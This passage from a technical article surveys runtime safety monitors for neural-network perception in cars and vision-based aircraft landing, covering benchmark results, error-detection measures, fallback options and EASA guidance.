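A simpler alternative to the semantic basis is a monitor that predicts only the seven current values and stores the earlier ones. In a simulated crossing with three pedestrians, the margin for front clearance over the longest window was 0.56 with the semantic basis and 2.25 with the simpler monitor. The semantic-basis monitor could certify 87% of moments as safe, and the simpler monitor 60%. For the shortest window, the simpler monitor had the smaller margin.

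They also tested both on driving data from Waymo. The next table covers the three quantities they class as safety-critical, *p*_s, *p*_τ and *p*_h. Each rule requires the quantity to have stayed within its limit over the last few steps.

| Quantity | Moments that were safe | Semantic basis: certified safe | Semantic basis: unsafe moments certified safe | Simpler monitor: certified safe | Simpler monitor: unsafe moments certified safe |
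|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*_s | 96% | 85.0% | 31.9% | 71.9% | 10.4% |
| *p*_τ | 62% | 32.6% | 7.4% | 16.3% | 1.4% |
| *p*_h | 40% | 21.2% | 2.0% | 14.1% | 0.3% |

In the first row, the monitor with the semantic basis certified almost a third of the unsafe moments as safe. Its guarantee allows this, because it only requires the lower bound to be correct with at least 90% probability at a randomly chosen moment. Only 4% of moments were unsafe, so a monitor could certify all the unsafe moments as safe and still stay within the permitted 10% error rate. The guarantee averages over all moments, so it offers the least protection when violations are rare, as they are for most safety rules.

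Hoxha and colleagues also calculated a stronger guarantee, under which the bound must hold at every moment of a drive for at least 90% of drives. With this margin, neither monitor certified any unsafe moment in the test. But the margin also limited the semantic basis to certifying only 52% of moments for the first quantity and less than 5% for each of the other two.

Both guarantees assume that new drives come from the same distribution as the calibration drives. The Waymo test also leaves out the hardest part of perception, which is finding people in camera images. The network only had to judge distances and movements in small bird's-eye drawings that the researchers rendered from the dataset, with the surrounding road users already marked. If a car made such drawings from its own detector's output, a pedestrian the detector missed would be absent from the drawing, and the monitor would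 leave her out when it calculated clearances.

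## The 2021 benchmark of monitors learned from training data

Engineers who have neither a second sensor nor a usable rule about labels can still use data-based monitors, which need only the network's training data. Ferreira and colleagues tested three of these monitors in their 2021 paper and conclude in the abstract that they are "no more accurate than a random monitor".

### Three ways to recognise an ordinary image

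The first monitor, which Ferreira and colleagues call ALOOC, redraws the image and raises an alarm when the result differs too much from the original. Sabokrou, Khalooei and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection*, trained two networks against each other on images of a single class. One network redraws each image, and the other learns to distinguish the redrawn images from real ones. After training, the first network redraws images of its own class well and distorts everything else. Each class needs its own monitor, so a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign needs 43 monitors.

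The second monitor reads values inside the network. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, record the lowest and highest value that each neuron in a layer takes for the correctly classified training images of a class. Their worked example has two neurons. For the five training images of one class, the neurons output (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The first neuron therefore ranges from 0 to 0.04 and the second from 0.27 to 0.39, and these two ranges form a box:

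[0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]

When the network assigns a new image to this class, the monitor checks whether the image's two values lie in the box. Here are three invented images:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.35 | inside the box, accepted |
| 0.04 | 0.39 | inside the box, accepted |
| 0.045 | 0.33 | outside the box, alarm |

The monitor accepts the second image although no training image combined two such high values. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting the training images of a class into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each. The third image may be a false alarm, since it falls just outside the box. Enlarging the box by a quarter around its centre would make the monitor accept it, along with more images that don't belong.

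A value outside the box shows that the network is responding in a way it never did to a training image of that class. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a value inside the box does not prove that the label is correct. If a picture of something else produces 0.01 and 0.35, the monitor accepts the wrong label, whether or not engineers can tell what the two neurons respond to.

ODIN, the third monitor, uses the network's confidence. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first apply temperature scaling with a very large constant, 1,000 in the benchmark. For the missed pedestrian with raw scores of 5, 1 and 0, this lowers the confidence from 0.976 to 0.334, barely above one third. With *N* classes and a constant *T*, the result is roughly

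(1/*N*) · (1 + (*x*max − *x̄*)/*T*)

where *x*max is the highest raw score and *x̄* the average of them all. So ODIN's score depends on how far the winning class is above the average, while ordinary confidence depends mostly on its lead over the runner-up. ODIN also alters the image very slightly before classifying it, which tends to raise the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. If the score is still below a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

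### 79 test sets and one number for each

Ferreira and colleagues used LeNet, a small network design from the 1990s with about 100,000 adjustable numbers. They trained it separately on images of German traffic signs and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and cars. Each of their 79 test sets mixes images of a familiar kind that the network had not trained on with unfamiliar images of a single kind, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

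The benchmark used five kinds of unusual images. Some showed classes absent from the network's training data, such as Belgian signs mixed in with German ones. Others had tiny alterations like those an attacker would make to cause errors. The other three kinds showed changed conditions such as snow, fog or rotation, contained noise, or imitated severe sensor failures such as black frames. The researchers set every threshold using only familiar images, because nobody can know in advance which unusual images a car will encounter.

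The benchmark scored each monitor with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses four counts: correct alarms (*TP*), false alarms (*FP*), missed unfamiliar images (*FN*) and familiar images correctly accepted (*TN*).

MCC = (*TP*·*TN* − *FP*·*FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

A perfect monitor has an MCC of 1, one that raises alarms at random scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. Accuracy would be misleading because, if a fifth of the images are unfamiliar, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 80% of the time, but its MCC counts as 0.

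Two published results for the reconstruction monitor show how the coefficient behaves. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for traffic signs, per 1,000 images, of which about 200 were unfamiliar.

| | Heavy snow | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images flagged | 142 | 142 |
| Unfamiliar images missed | 58 | 58 |
| Familiar images flagged | 0 | 744 |
| Familiar images accepted | 800 | 56 |
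| MCC | 0.81 | −0.28 |

The monitor found the same share of unfamiliar images both times, and the whole difference comes from false alarms.

### Mostly near zero, with two exceptions

The paper has tables for 11 of the 79 sets, none of them with noise or sensor failures. These are the MCC values for nine of the 11:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Reconstruction | Boxes | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
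| German signs | Belgian signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| German signs | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | German signs | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| German signs | attacked signs | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | attacked photographs | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| German signs | heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| German signs | dense fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | heavy snow | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
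| CIFAR-10 | dense fog | 0.47 | −0.00 | −0.01 |

No monitor scored above 0.09 on the other two sets, which had rotated images. The sentence in the abstract fairly summarizes most results, but it is too sweeping for the reconstruction monitor, which did well on snowy signs and moderately well on foggy photographs. An engineer could hardly have relied on that monitor, because it failed on snowy photographs and did worse than chance on foggy signs, and the engineer could not have predicted this from the familiar images.

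The 0.81 also needs some caution, because the monitor's false alarm rate was 0% in one of the snow and fog tests and 93% in the other. The rate should be the same in both, since it depends only on the familiar images, which the researchers left unaltered. Ferreira and colleagues don't explain the gap, but they tried two training procedures for this monitor, so the two results may come from different versions.

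The 2021 benchmark also measured how a monitor affects the whole system when every image is familiar. In this test, an alarm cancels the classifier's decision, which helps if the decision was wrong and hurts if it was right.

| System | German signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| With reconstruction | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| With boxes | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| With ODIN | 0.50 | 0.64 |

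Every monitor made the system worse. When a classifier is nearly always right, a monitor has few errors to catch and many correct decisions it could cancel, so even a modest false alarm rate does more harm than good by this measure. The coefficient doesn't reflect that, in a car, a needless alarm may do less harm than a missed pedestrian. But a monitor that cancels a large share of correct decisions would leave the car with few decisions it could use.

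The monitors were also slower than the classifier. Each took about 96% of the combined computing time of monitor and classifier. The reconstruction monitor needed 0.22 seconds per image and 99 megabytes of memory, compared with 0.007 seconds and 4 megabytes for LeNet.

### Is the test too harsh?

LeNet was already old in 2021, and Ferreira and colleagues list the lack of bigger networks as a limitation. That limitation matters for boxes and ODIN, which read values from the network, but it can't explain the failures of the reconstruction monitor, which uses only the image.

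The thresholds are more open to criticism. For the reconstruction monitor, the researchers set each class's threshold at its average reconstruction error in training. If the errors are spread evenly around that average, the monitor will reject half of all familiar images. In the three tests with new classes, it rejected 50% to 63% of the familiar images. A more lenient threshold would have avoided many of these false alarms.

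But the threshold doesn't explain all of the monitor's errors. When the unfamiliar images were Belgian signs, the monitor flagged 51% of them and 50% of the German signs. If its score separated the two groups at all well, it would have flagged a clearly larger share of the Belgian signs, even with a badly chosen threshold.

The ODIN results on traffic signs are harder to understand. The monitor rejected between 85% and 100% of the familiar signs, even though the researchers used the lowest score of any training image as the threshold. With that threshold, the monitor accepts every training image and should accept nearly all new images of the same kind. The high rejection rate is also hard to reconcile with a system score as high as 0.50. Something other than the method may have gone wrong.

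Liang and colleagues had tuned ODIN using unfamiliar images. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), they tried 21 strengths for the small alteration on an even mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, and repeated this for each collection of unfamiliar images. Ferreira and colleagues call such tuning unrealistic, and for a safety monitor they are right, because engineers who had examples of the images that will cause trouble could train the network on them.

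Choosing a threshold is difficult even with labelled errors. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tuned 24 monitors against nine kinds of threat, with four different mixtures of tuning images. They first used F1, a common measure that balances missed errors against false alarms, to choose the threshold. In 116 of the 864 runs, the resulting threshold rejected every test image.

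The benchmark's box monitor also differs from the original by Henzinger and colleagues, which checks every neuron in a layer and uses two dimensions only for a figure. Ferreira and colleagues compressed the neuron values to two dimensions before drawing boxes. On the German signs, Henzinger and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 training images per class were too few for the boxes to stabilize, and they enlarged the boxes by 10%.

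Three methods are a small sample, even if each outperformed the alternatives in its original paper. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, surveyed many more and concluded that no single monitor covers all the risks. In hindsight, the benchmark's most important omission is the simplest monitor, which raises an alarm when the network's ordinary confidence is low. Ferreira and colleagues mention it but consider it unreliable, because networks can be confident and wrong.

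### An unfamiliar image is not a wrong prediction

The scores for the 11 sets measure how well a monitor recognises unfamiliar images. An alarm on a snowy stop sign counts as a success even if LeNet reads the sign correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should instead be judged by whether it rejects wrong predictions. Ferreira and Guiochet, who worked on the benchmark, co-wrote the paper.

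One objection is that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images step by step, the accuracy of a ResNet-34 network fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. These figures don't show where the images stop being familiar. In any labelled test set, however, comparing a prediction with its label shows whether the prediction is wrong.

The other objection would hold even with a clear boundary. Suppose a perfect detector of unfamiliar images receives 1,000 original images and 1,000 at the first level of brightening, and flags exactly the brightened ones.

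| | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, all accepted | 937 | 63 |
| Brightened images, all rejected | 804 | 196 |

This detector makes no mistakes at its own task, but as a safety monitor it misses 63 of the network's 259 errors, about a quarter, and four in five of its alarms are false.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that assess such benefits and drawbacks separately. In the simplest case, where every error is equally dangerous, each measure is a share of all images. The safety gain is the share where the monitor catches an error (9.8% here), the residual hazard is the share where it misses one (3.2%), and the availability cost is the share where it rejects a correct prediction (40.2%).

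Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors of unfamiliar images in 54 scenarios, pairing two larger networks with 27 collections of unfamiliar images. When those images showed new classes, every prediction about them was wrong, so the detectors raised no false alarms. The median detector still caught less than 93% of all errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. The detectors missed more errors when the images were altered or attacked.

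Real monitors also ranked differently depending on what they were meant to detect. Of the six monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared, the box monitor caught the most errors, which the usual test with unfamiliar images would not have shown. A simple version without clusters caught 77% of errors on average, and 68% of its alarms were correct. This is much better than the 2021 results suggest, but the test sets contained far more errors than normal driving would, which makes an alarm more likely to be correct.

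Ferreira and colleagues adopted the new target in their later survey, and Dario and colleagues used it for their runway experiment. They still recommend testing against each kind of unfamiliar image, since a monitor may catch errors in fog but miss them at night.

### Detecting actual errors

Research on this target often reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. A useless monitor has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Calculating AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, so a high value doesn't guarantee that engineers will find a good threshold.

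*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared five scores on familiar CIFAR-10 images, using a network about a hundred times larger than LeNet. Ordinary confidence reached an AUROC of 0.923. The distance between the network's internal values for an image and the average for its class reached only 0.822. A combination of distance and confidence scores reached 0.881, so adding distance made the monitor worse than confidence alone.

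Gogulapati also set thresholds, using 1,000 labelled images to ensure with 95% confidence that at most 5% of accepted predictions would be wrong. The best score was entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its softmax values over the classes. On 10,000 test images, the entropy monitor caught about 534 of the network's 708 errors and rejected about 980 correct predictions, which gives an MCC of about 0.46 for detecting errors. These results come from a single training run on clean images.

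The network was fairly sure of its answer in the remaining 174 errors. A monitor could test whether such a prediction is fragile by changing the image slightly and checking whether the label stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tried this with six mild changes, including a small rotation, blur and added noise. On clean images, the test detected errors less well than confidence did in every family of networks they tested, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computing on ordinary convolutional networks.

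They also give a reason. Let γ be the lead of the highest raw score over the second highest, and let Δ be the list of changes in the raw scores when the image changes. The label can flip only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

Confidence already reflects the lead γ, so the extra check helps only if wrong predictions shift more than correct ones with the same lead. On clean images, they shifted hardly any more. The check was more useful when something had distorted the confidence. It separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence.

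*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that learns instead from a perception system's recorded mistakes. It groups driving conditions such as weather, type of street, time of day and image contrast, and learns readable rules that identify the groups in which the system tends to fail. On the paper's driving data, the monitor improved safety more than existing monitors while keeping the system available. But a monitor given only the driving conditions must treat two images taken in the same conditions alike. It couldn't have distinguished the two simulated runs at 27 miles per hour, in which AlexNet missed the car in one position and found it in another.

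The broadest comparison is Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. They tested 20 monitors on modern networks trained on ImageNet, using 77 altered or unusually difficult image sets for each network. Part of their results, as average AUROC for detecting errors:

| Monitor | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
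| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The Mahalanobis and nearest-image distances come from research on unfamiliar images, and on the first network they do no better than chance at finding errors. Ordinary confidence outperforms every other method in the table except CANARY, Shin and Kim's own method, which improves on it by less than 0.01.

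CANARY removes the main directions in which the network's inner values vary, because those mostly separate the classes, and the network's confidence already contains that information. In the remaining directions, it measures how far the image is from correctly classified training images of the predicted class, then combines this distance with the confidence. Across five networks, its AUROC matched or beat that of confidence alone in 379 of 385 tests and was only slightly lower in the other six.

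Shin and Kim state that the monitor can't detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class, because the confidence is high and the distance is small. This could happen with a pedestrian in dark clothes who looks like ordinary background to the network.

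## Monitoring runway detection during landing

An aircraft on final approach should be easier to monitor than a car in traffic, because there is a runway ahead and instruments other than the camera measure the aircraft's position. Dario and colleagues consider redundant observation particularly difficult in computer vision. In April 2026, they used this setting to combine one rule with two monitors learned from training data.

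In vision-based landing, software calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in a camera image. The experiment covers only the step of finding the runway. YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, draws a box around whatever it identifies as a runway.

### Three checks in a row

The checks run one after another, and each can reject the image. A position rule and an image check come before the detector, and an activation check comes after it.

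The position rule is a form of operational-domain monitoring, which checks whether a system is working in the conditions its engineers designed it for. Those conditions are its operational design domain (ODD). Dario and colleagues list four. The runway has the usual markings, the aircraft is in the landing cone of exactly one runway, the whole runway is visible, and it is clear daylight without fog or rain. The landing cone is a set of ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude:

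| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres) |
| Angle of the descent path | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Sideways angle from the approach line | up to 4° either way |
| Roll | up to 10° either way |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | up to 10° either way |

For example, an aircraft 3,700 metres out and 200 metres above the runway is on a path of about 3.1 degrees, which the rule accepts. At a height of 300 metres the angle is 4.6 degrees, so the rule rejects the image.

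Dario and colleagues assume that satellite navigation would supply the aircraft's position and that inertial sensors would supply its attitude. In the experiment, both came from records stored with each computer-generated image, so the test includes no sensor errors. The monitor checks only the cone because the records contain no weather information.

The position rule comes from a description of intended use, not from a list of hazards like the runway robot's rules. Breaking it means only that the engineers' evidence about the detector may no longer apply, whereas breaking one of the robot's rules meant danger. The position rule also doesn't check whether the detector has found the runway, so an aircraft can be in the middle of the cone while the detector draws its box around a motorway.

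The image check, adapted from work by Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, reduces each picture to four numbers: brightness, saturation (the strength of the colours), the amount of edges, and entropy. Entropy measures how varied the pixel values are. If *p*ᵢ is the share of pixels with value *i*, the usual definition is

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

This is 0 for a uniformly grey picture and 8 for one in which all 256 grey levels are equally common. For each of the four numbers, the monitor fits a curve to the values in the training images and sets a cut-off that excludes the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. It rejects a picture if any of the four numbers lies beyond its cut-off. Blur removes edges and noise adds them, so the check can react to both without any information about runways.

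The activation check is a box monitor like the one in the 2021 benchmark. It is built from the values that the detector's last layer produces for correct detections.

### Counting caught errors and lost results

The detector counts as correct if it finds the runway and reports nothing else. It has found the runway if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the area they cover together, is at least 0.7, whereas most applications use 0.5. A box of exactly the right size fails if it is 18% of its width too far to one side, because the ratio is then 0.82/1.18, or 0.69. Some of the errors below may therefore be modest inaccuracies, but they count the same as missed runways.

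Dario and colleagues score the monitors on the three measures from the previous section: safety gain (errors caught), residual hazard (errors missed) and availability cost (correct results rejected), each as a share of all images. The first two add up to the detector's error rate. Guerin and colleagues originally defined the measures more generally, with one score for how safe the system remains after a prediction and another for how well it can carry out its mission. In their version, safety gain is the monitor's average effect on the safety score, and it can be negative if needless alarms create danger. The landing experiment uses the simpler version, which counts a needless alarm as lost service and never as a hazard.

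### Half the errors, at the cost of two in five correct results

Dario and colleagues trained the detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways, all inside the landing cone. They had to discard more than a third of the original training images because those lay outside the cone. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images, which show 79 other runways. The first three columns of figures are published percentages of all test images, and the last column is calculated from them.

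| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position rule | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image check | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Activation check | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| Position rule and image check | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5% |
| Position rule and activation check | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
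| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

The detector was wrong on about 447 images and right on 1,765. Together, the three monitors rejected 215 of the wrong results (48%) and 688 of the correct ones (39%), so about one in four of their rejections was justified.

The last column is the most discouraging, because 17.7% of the results the monitor accepts are still wrong, compared with 20.2% of all results without a monitor. Discarding the same number of images at random would have done almost as well, catching 41% of the errors and leaving the error rate at 20.2%.

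Most of the improvement comes from the activation check, which rejected 20% of the wrong results and only 8% of the correct ones. The image check rejected 20% of the wrong results and 19% of the correct ones, so on ordinary images its alarms were almost unrelated to errors. Adding it to the other two monitors caught another 2.3% and discarded another 10.8%, without making the accepted results more reliable. The correlation coefficient from the 2021 benchmark is about 0.15 for the activation check alone and about 0.07 for all three monitors together.

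Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, 12.7. But monitors with the same individual rates and unrelated alarms would have caught about 10.2%, slightly more than the 9.7% observed, so these monitors complement each other no better than three that raised alarms at random.

The position rule was never meant to find errors, so an engineer could reasonably count every rejection outside the cone as justified. But inside the cone, the other two monitors still rejected about three correct results for every error they caught. The detector was wrong on 22% of the images outside the cone and 20% of those inside, so leaving the designed conditions hardly affected its error rate.

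The image check rejected 19% of the test images. It uses four numbers, each with a 1% cut-off at both ends, so it should reject at most 8% of images that resemble the training set. The 79 new runways probably have surroundings unlike those of the 22 training runways, in which case the check is reacting to unfamiliar airports.

These results come from single computer-generated images and one small detector. The dataset also contains real footage, but Dario and colleagues left it out because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images. A more accurate detector wouldn't necessarily make the monitors more useful. If a detector were wrong on 1% of images and the monitors still caught 48% of its errors and discarded 39% of its correct results, only about one alarm in 80 would correspond to an actual error.

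### What engineers know about a runway

In the landing cone, the operating conditions require a runway to be fully visible, so a detector that reports no runway is always wrong. Engineers can therefore write a useful rule that the detector's output must contain at least one box whenever these conditions hold. The same rule would not work for pedestrian detection on a road, where there may be no pedestrians to detect.

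Dario and colleagues did not test this rule, but their figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. Each test image shows exactly one runway. The detector found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its boxes were correct, so it must have produced about 1,990 boxes for 2,212 images. At least 220 images therefore had no box. (The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Missing 21.9% of the runways should give an error rate of at least 21.9%, but the reported rate is 20.2%, which would put the minimum closer to 180 images.) This one-line rule would thus have caught errors in at least 8 to 10% of all images, about as many as the three monitors together, without rejecting any correct result.

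A landing system would probably detect these misses anyway, because it can't calculate a position without a box. Boxes in the wrong place are more dangerous. A monitor could check for those by calculating where the runway should appear in the image from the aircraft's measured position and attitude and the runway's stored location. This would provide a redundant source of information, which isn't available for the missed pedestrian.

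The check would need more accurate measurements than the position rule, since the cone extends almost 400 metres to either side at its far end. An aircraft with satellite navigation accurate enough to check every box also has less need of the camera. If the camera is a backup for when satellite navigation fails, the check fails when the aircraft needs the camera.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a check that uses the network's own predictions. The network predicts where several known points on the runway appear in the image. If the predictions are right, a single aircraft position fits all of them, apart from small errors. The monitor measures the remaining mismatch, called the residual. The idea comes from satellite receivers, which can detect a faulty satellite because they use signals from more satellites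 than they need to calculate a position.

On ordinary validation images, the residuals closely followed the chi-squared distribution that the theory predicts, so engineers can use that distribution to choose an alarm threshold. The researchers then created artificial errors by moving points at the runway's far end to 184 metres in front of their true locations, and compared the resulting residuals with the ordinary ones. The test covers an error that makes the points inconsistent with one another. If the network instead marked every point correctly on a parallel runway with the same dimensions, some aircraft position would fit them all, and the monitor would accept the wrong runway.

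### Perfect scores from rejecting everything

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity, which gave 15 new sets of 2,212 images each. They left out the position rule because the alterations don't change the aircraft's recorded position. The table shows some of the results, again as percentages of all images in the set.

| Alteration and level | Detector wrong | Image check: safety gain | Image check: availability cost | Images rejected by image check | Activation check: safety gain | Activation check: availability cost |
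|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 3 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 20.4 | 9.8 |
| Defocus blur, 3 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 38.4 | 100 | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Gaussian noise, 3 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 100 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Fog, 3 | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 94.7 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Frosted blur, 2 | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 19.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

In the first three rows, the image check leaves no residual hazard, but safety gain and availability cost add up to 100%, so it rejected every image, whether the network was right or wrong. A monitor that always raised an alarm would get the same scores. The check also rejected every image with defocus blur and noise at level 2.

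Rejecting everything can still be the right decision. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on four images in five, which is probably too unreliable for landing. Fog is harder to judge because the detector still worked fairly well, with an error rate of 29.3% at the highest level, and the image check discarded 94% of its correct results. Dario and colleagues accept this loss because such conditions are rare. Fog also violates the stated operating conditions. The position rule can't detect that without weather data, but the image check partly can.

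Frosted blur at level 2 is more worrying because the detector's error rate was nearly double that on unaltered images, yet the image check rejected almost exactly the same share of images. The check caught 16% of the errors and discarded 22% of the correct results. This blur apparently harms the detector while leaving the four numbers within their usual ranges.

The activation check did badly on noise. At level 3 it caught 6% of the errors and discarded 46% of the few correct results, probably because the detector found nothing in most of these images. The check examines the values belonging to each detected box, so it has nothing to examine when there is no box.

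### What can follow an alarm

The experiment ends when a monitor rejects an image, but a landing aircraft then needs a fallback. The crew can perform a go-around, breaking off the landing and climbing away to try again. The system can also hand control to the pilot or switch to another source of position, such as satellite navigation or a radio landing beam.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes an aircraft on the ground that a neural network steers along the centre line of a runway. Control can switch to a simpler fallback, much as in the Simplex architecture. The fallback might estimate the aircraft's position from its previous movement, contact a remote operator or stop the aircraft, which is an option only because the aircraft is already on the ground.

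In the air, a pilot's options after an alarm depend on how much time remains. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft takes about 77 seconds to fly from the far end of the landing cone to the near end. An alarm at the far end gives the pilot time to look outside, compare instruments and decide. At the near end, the aircraft is 6 to 10 metres above the ground and about two seconds from the runway, so a pilot who has not been following the approach can do very little.

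A system that takes one picture a second will take about 77 during this approach. If the monitors discarded 39% of correct results on every flight, they would raise some 30 needless alarms per landing, so the aircraft couldn't go around after every alarm. He et al. use temporal logic to ignore brief disturbances. One of their rules raises an alarm only when a heading error of more than 10 degrees persists for about ten seconds. A landing monitor could similarly wait for several rejected pictures in a row, but its warning would then come later.

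Waiting helps if the alarms are scattered at random over the approach, but much less if they depend on the airport. An image check that reacts to unfamiliar terrain may reject every picture of one approach and none of another. The experiment treats each image separately, so it doesn't show which pattern is more common. The detector's errors may also cluster by airport.

Needless go-arounds also use fuel, take time and add traffic around the airport, and an unexpected handover close to the ground is dangerous. The simple availability cost doesn't include this danger. The general definition by Guerin and colleagues could include it, but that would require an estimate of how much risk each kind of fallback adds.

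The choice of fallback can also undo the monitor's independence. If the monitor's position rule relies on satellite navigation and the fallback does too, a wrong satellite position can make the monitor reject a good camera result, and the same error can then guide the aircraft to the wrong place.

A car on a motorway can't go around as a landing aircraft can, and its driver may be looking at a phone, as in Tempe. At 30 metres per second, a driver who needs ten seconds to take over travels 300 metres before doing so. The car can stop, unlike an aircraft in flight, but in a motorway lane it may be hit from behind. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer, but to get there the car must detect lane markings and other vehicles, possibly with the same perception system that the monitor has just rejected.

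### What European regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its requirements for AI. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its guidance paper on AI for comment. The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, where a human may be present only remotely or not at all. Industry groups are also writing a standard, ED-324, scheduled for publication at the end of 2026 according to workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

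*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), written for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, sets out the questions that regulators should ask applicants, several of which concern monitoring. Regulators should ask what the boundaries of the intended operational domain are and whether the applicant's evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. They should also ask how the applicant will detect and manage falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour once the system is in use, how alerts and override work, and whether the human's expected role is realistic. The paper gives no maximum rate for missed errors or needless alarms.

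Torens and Gupta (2025) summarise certification guidance as mandatory supervision of the environmental conditions during operation and a check that operating conditions match the training distribution. In the landing experiment, the position rule supervises part of the operating conditions, and the image check is a version of the distribution check that compares pictures with the training set. With these two monitors and no activation check, 19.5% of the accepted results were wrong, compared with 20.2% without any monitor.

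Monitoring the operating conditions can still be useful, but its value depends on evidence gathered before the flight. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the June draft, explains that EASA treats the operational domain as a "proxy" for tracing each output back to a written requirement. Engineers show that the system works in the stated conditions, and the monitor checks that those conditions hold. This argument fails at the first step for YOLOv5-n, which is wrong on a fifth of the images inside its landing cone.

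Evidence for that first step is hard to collect. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report that EASA's guidance requires developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the operational design domain, with no critical gaps, and that existing methods struggle when the domain has many dimensions. The landing cone alone has six dimensions. If engineers divided each into ten steps, they would have a million combinations for every runway, without counting changes in light or season. The detector was trained on a total of 6,410 images.

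The stated conditions must also become requirements on the network. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on this. "Clear daylight" is an adequate instruction for a pilot, but an image check needs numerical limits. Limits on brightness and edges can exclude images of an unfamiliar airport in perfect weather while accepting images with frosted blur.

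Dario and colleagues consider the availability of the monitored system too low for safety-critical use. Their experiment includes no pilot and no procedure to follow after an alarm, so it leaves open EASA's questions about alerts, override and the human role.
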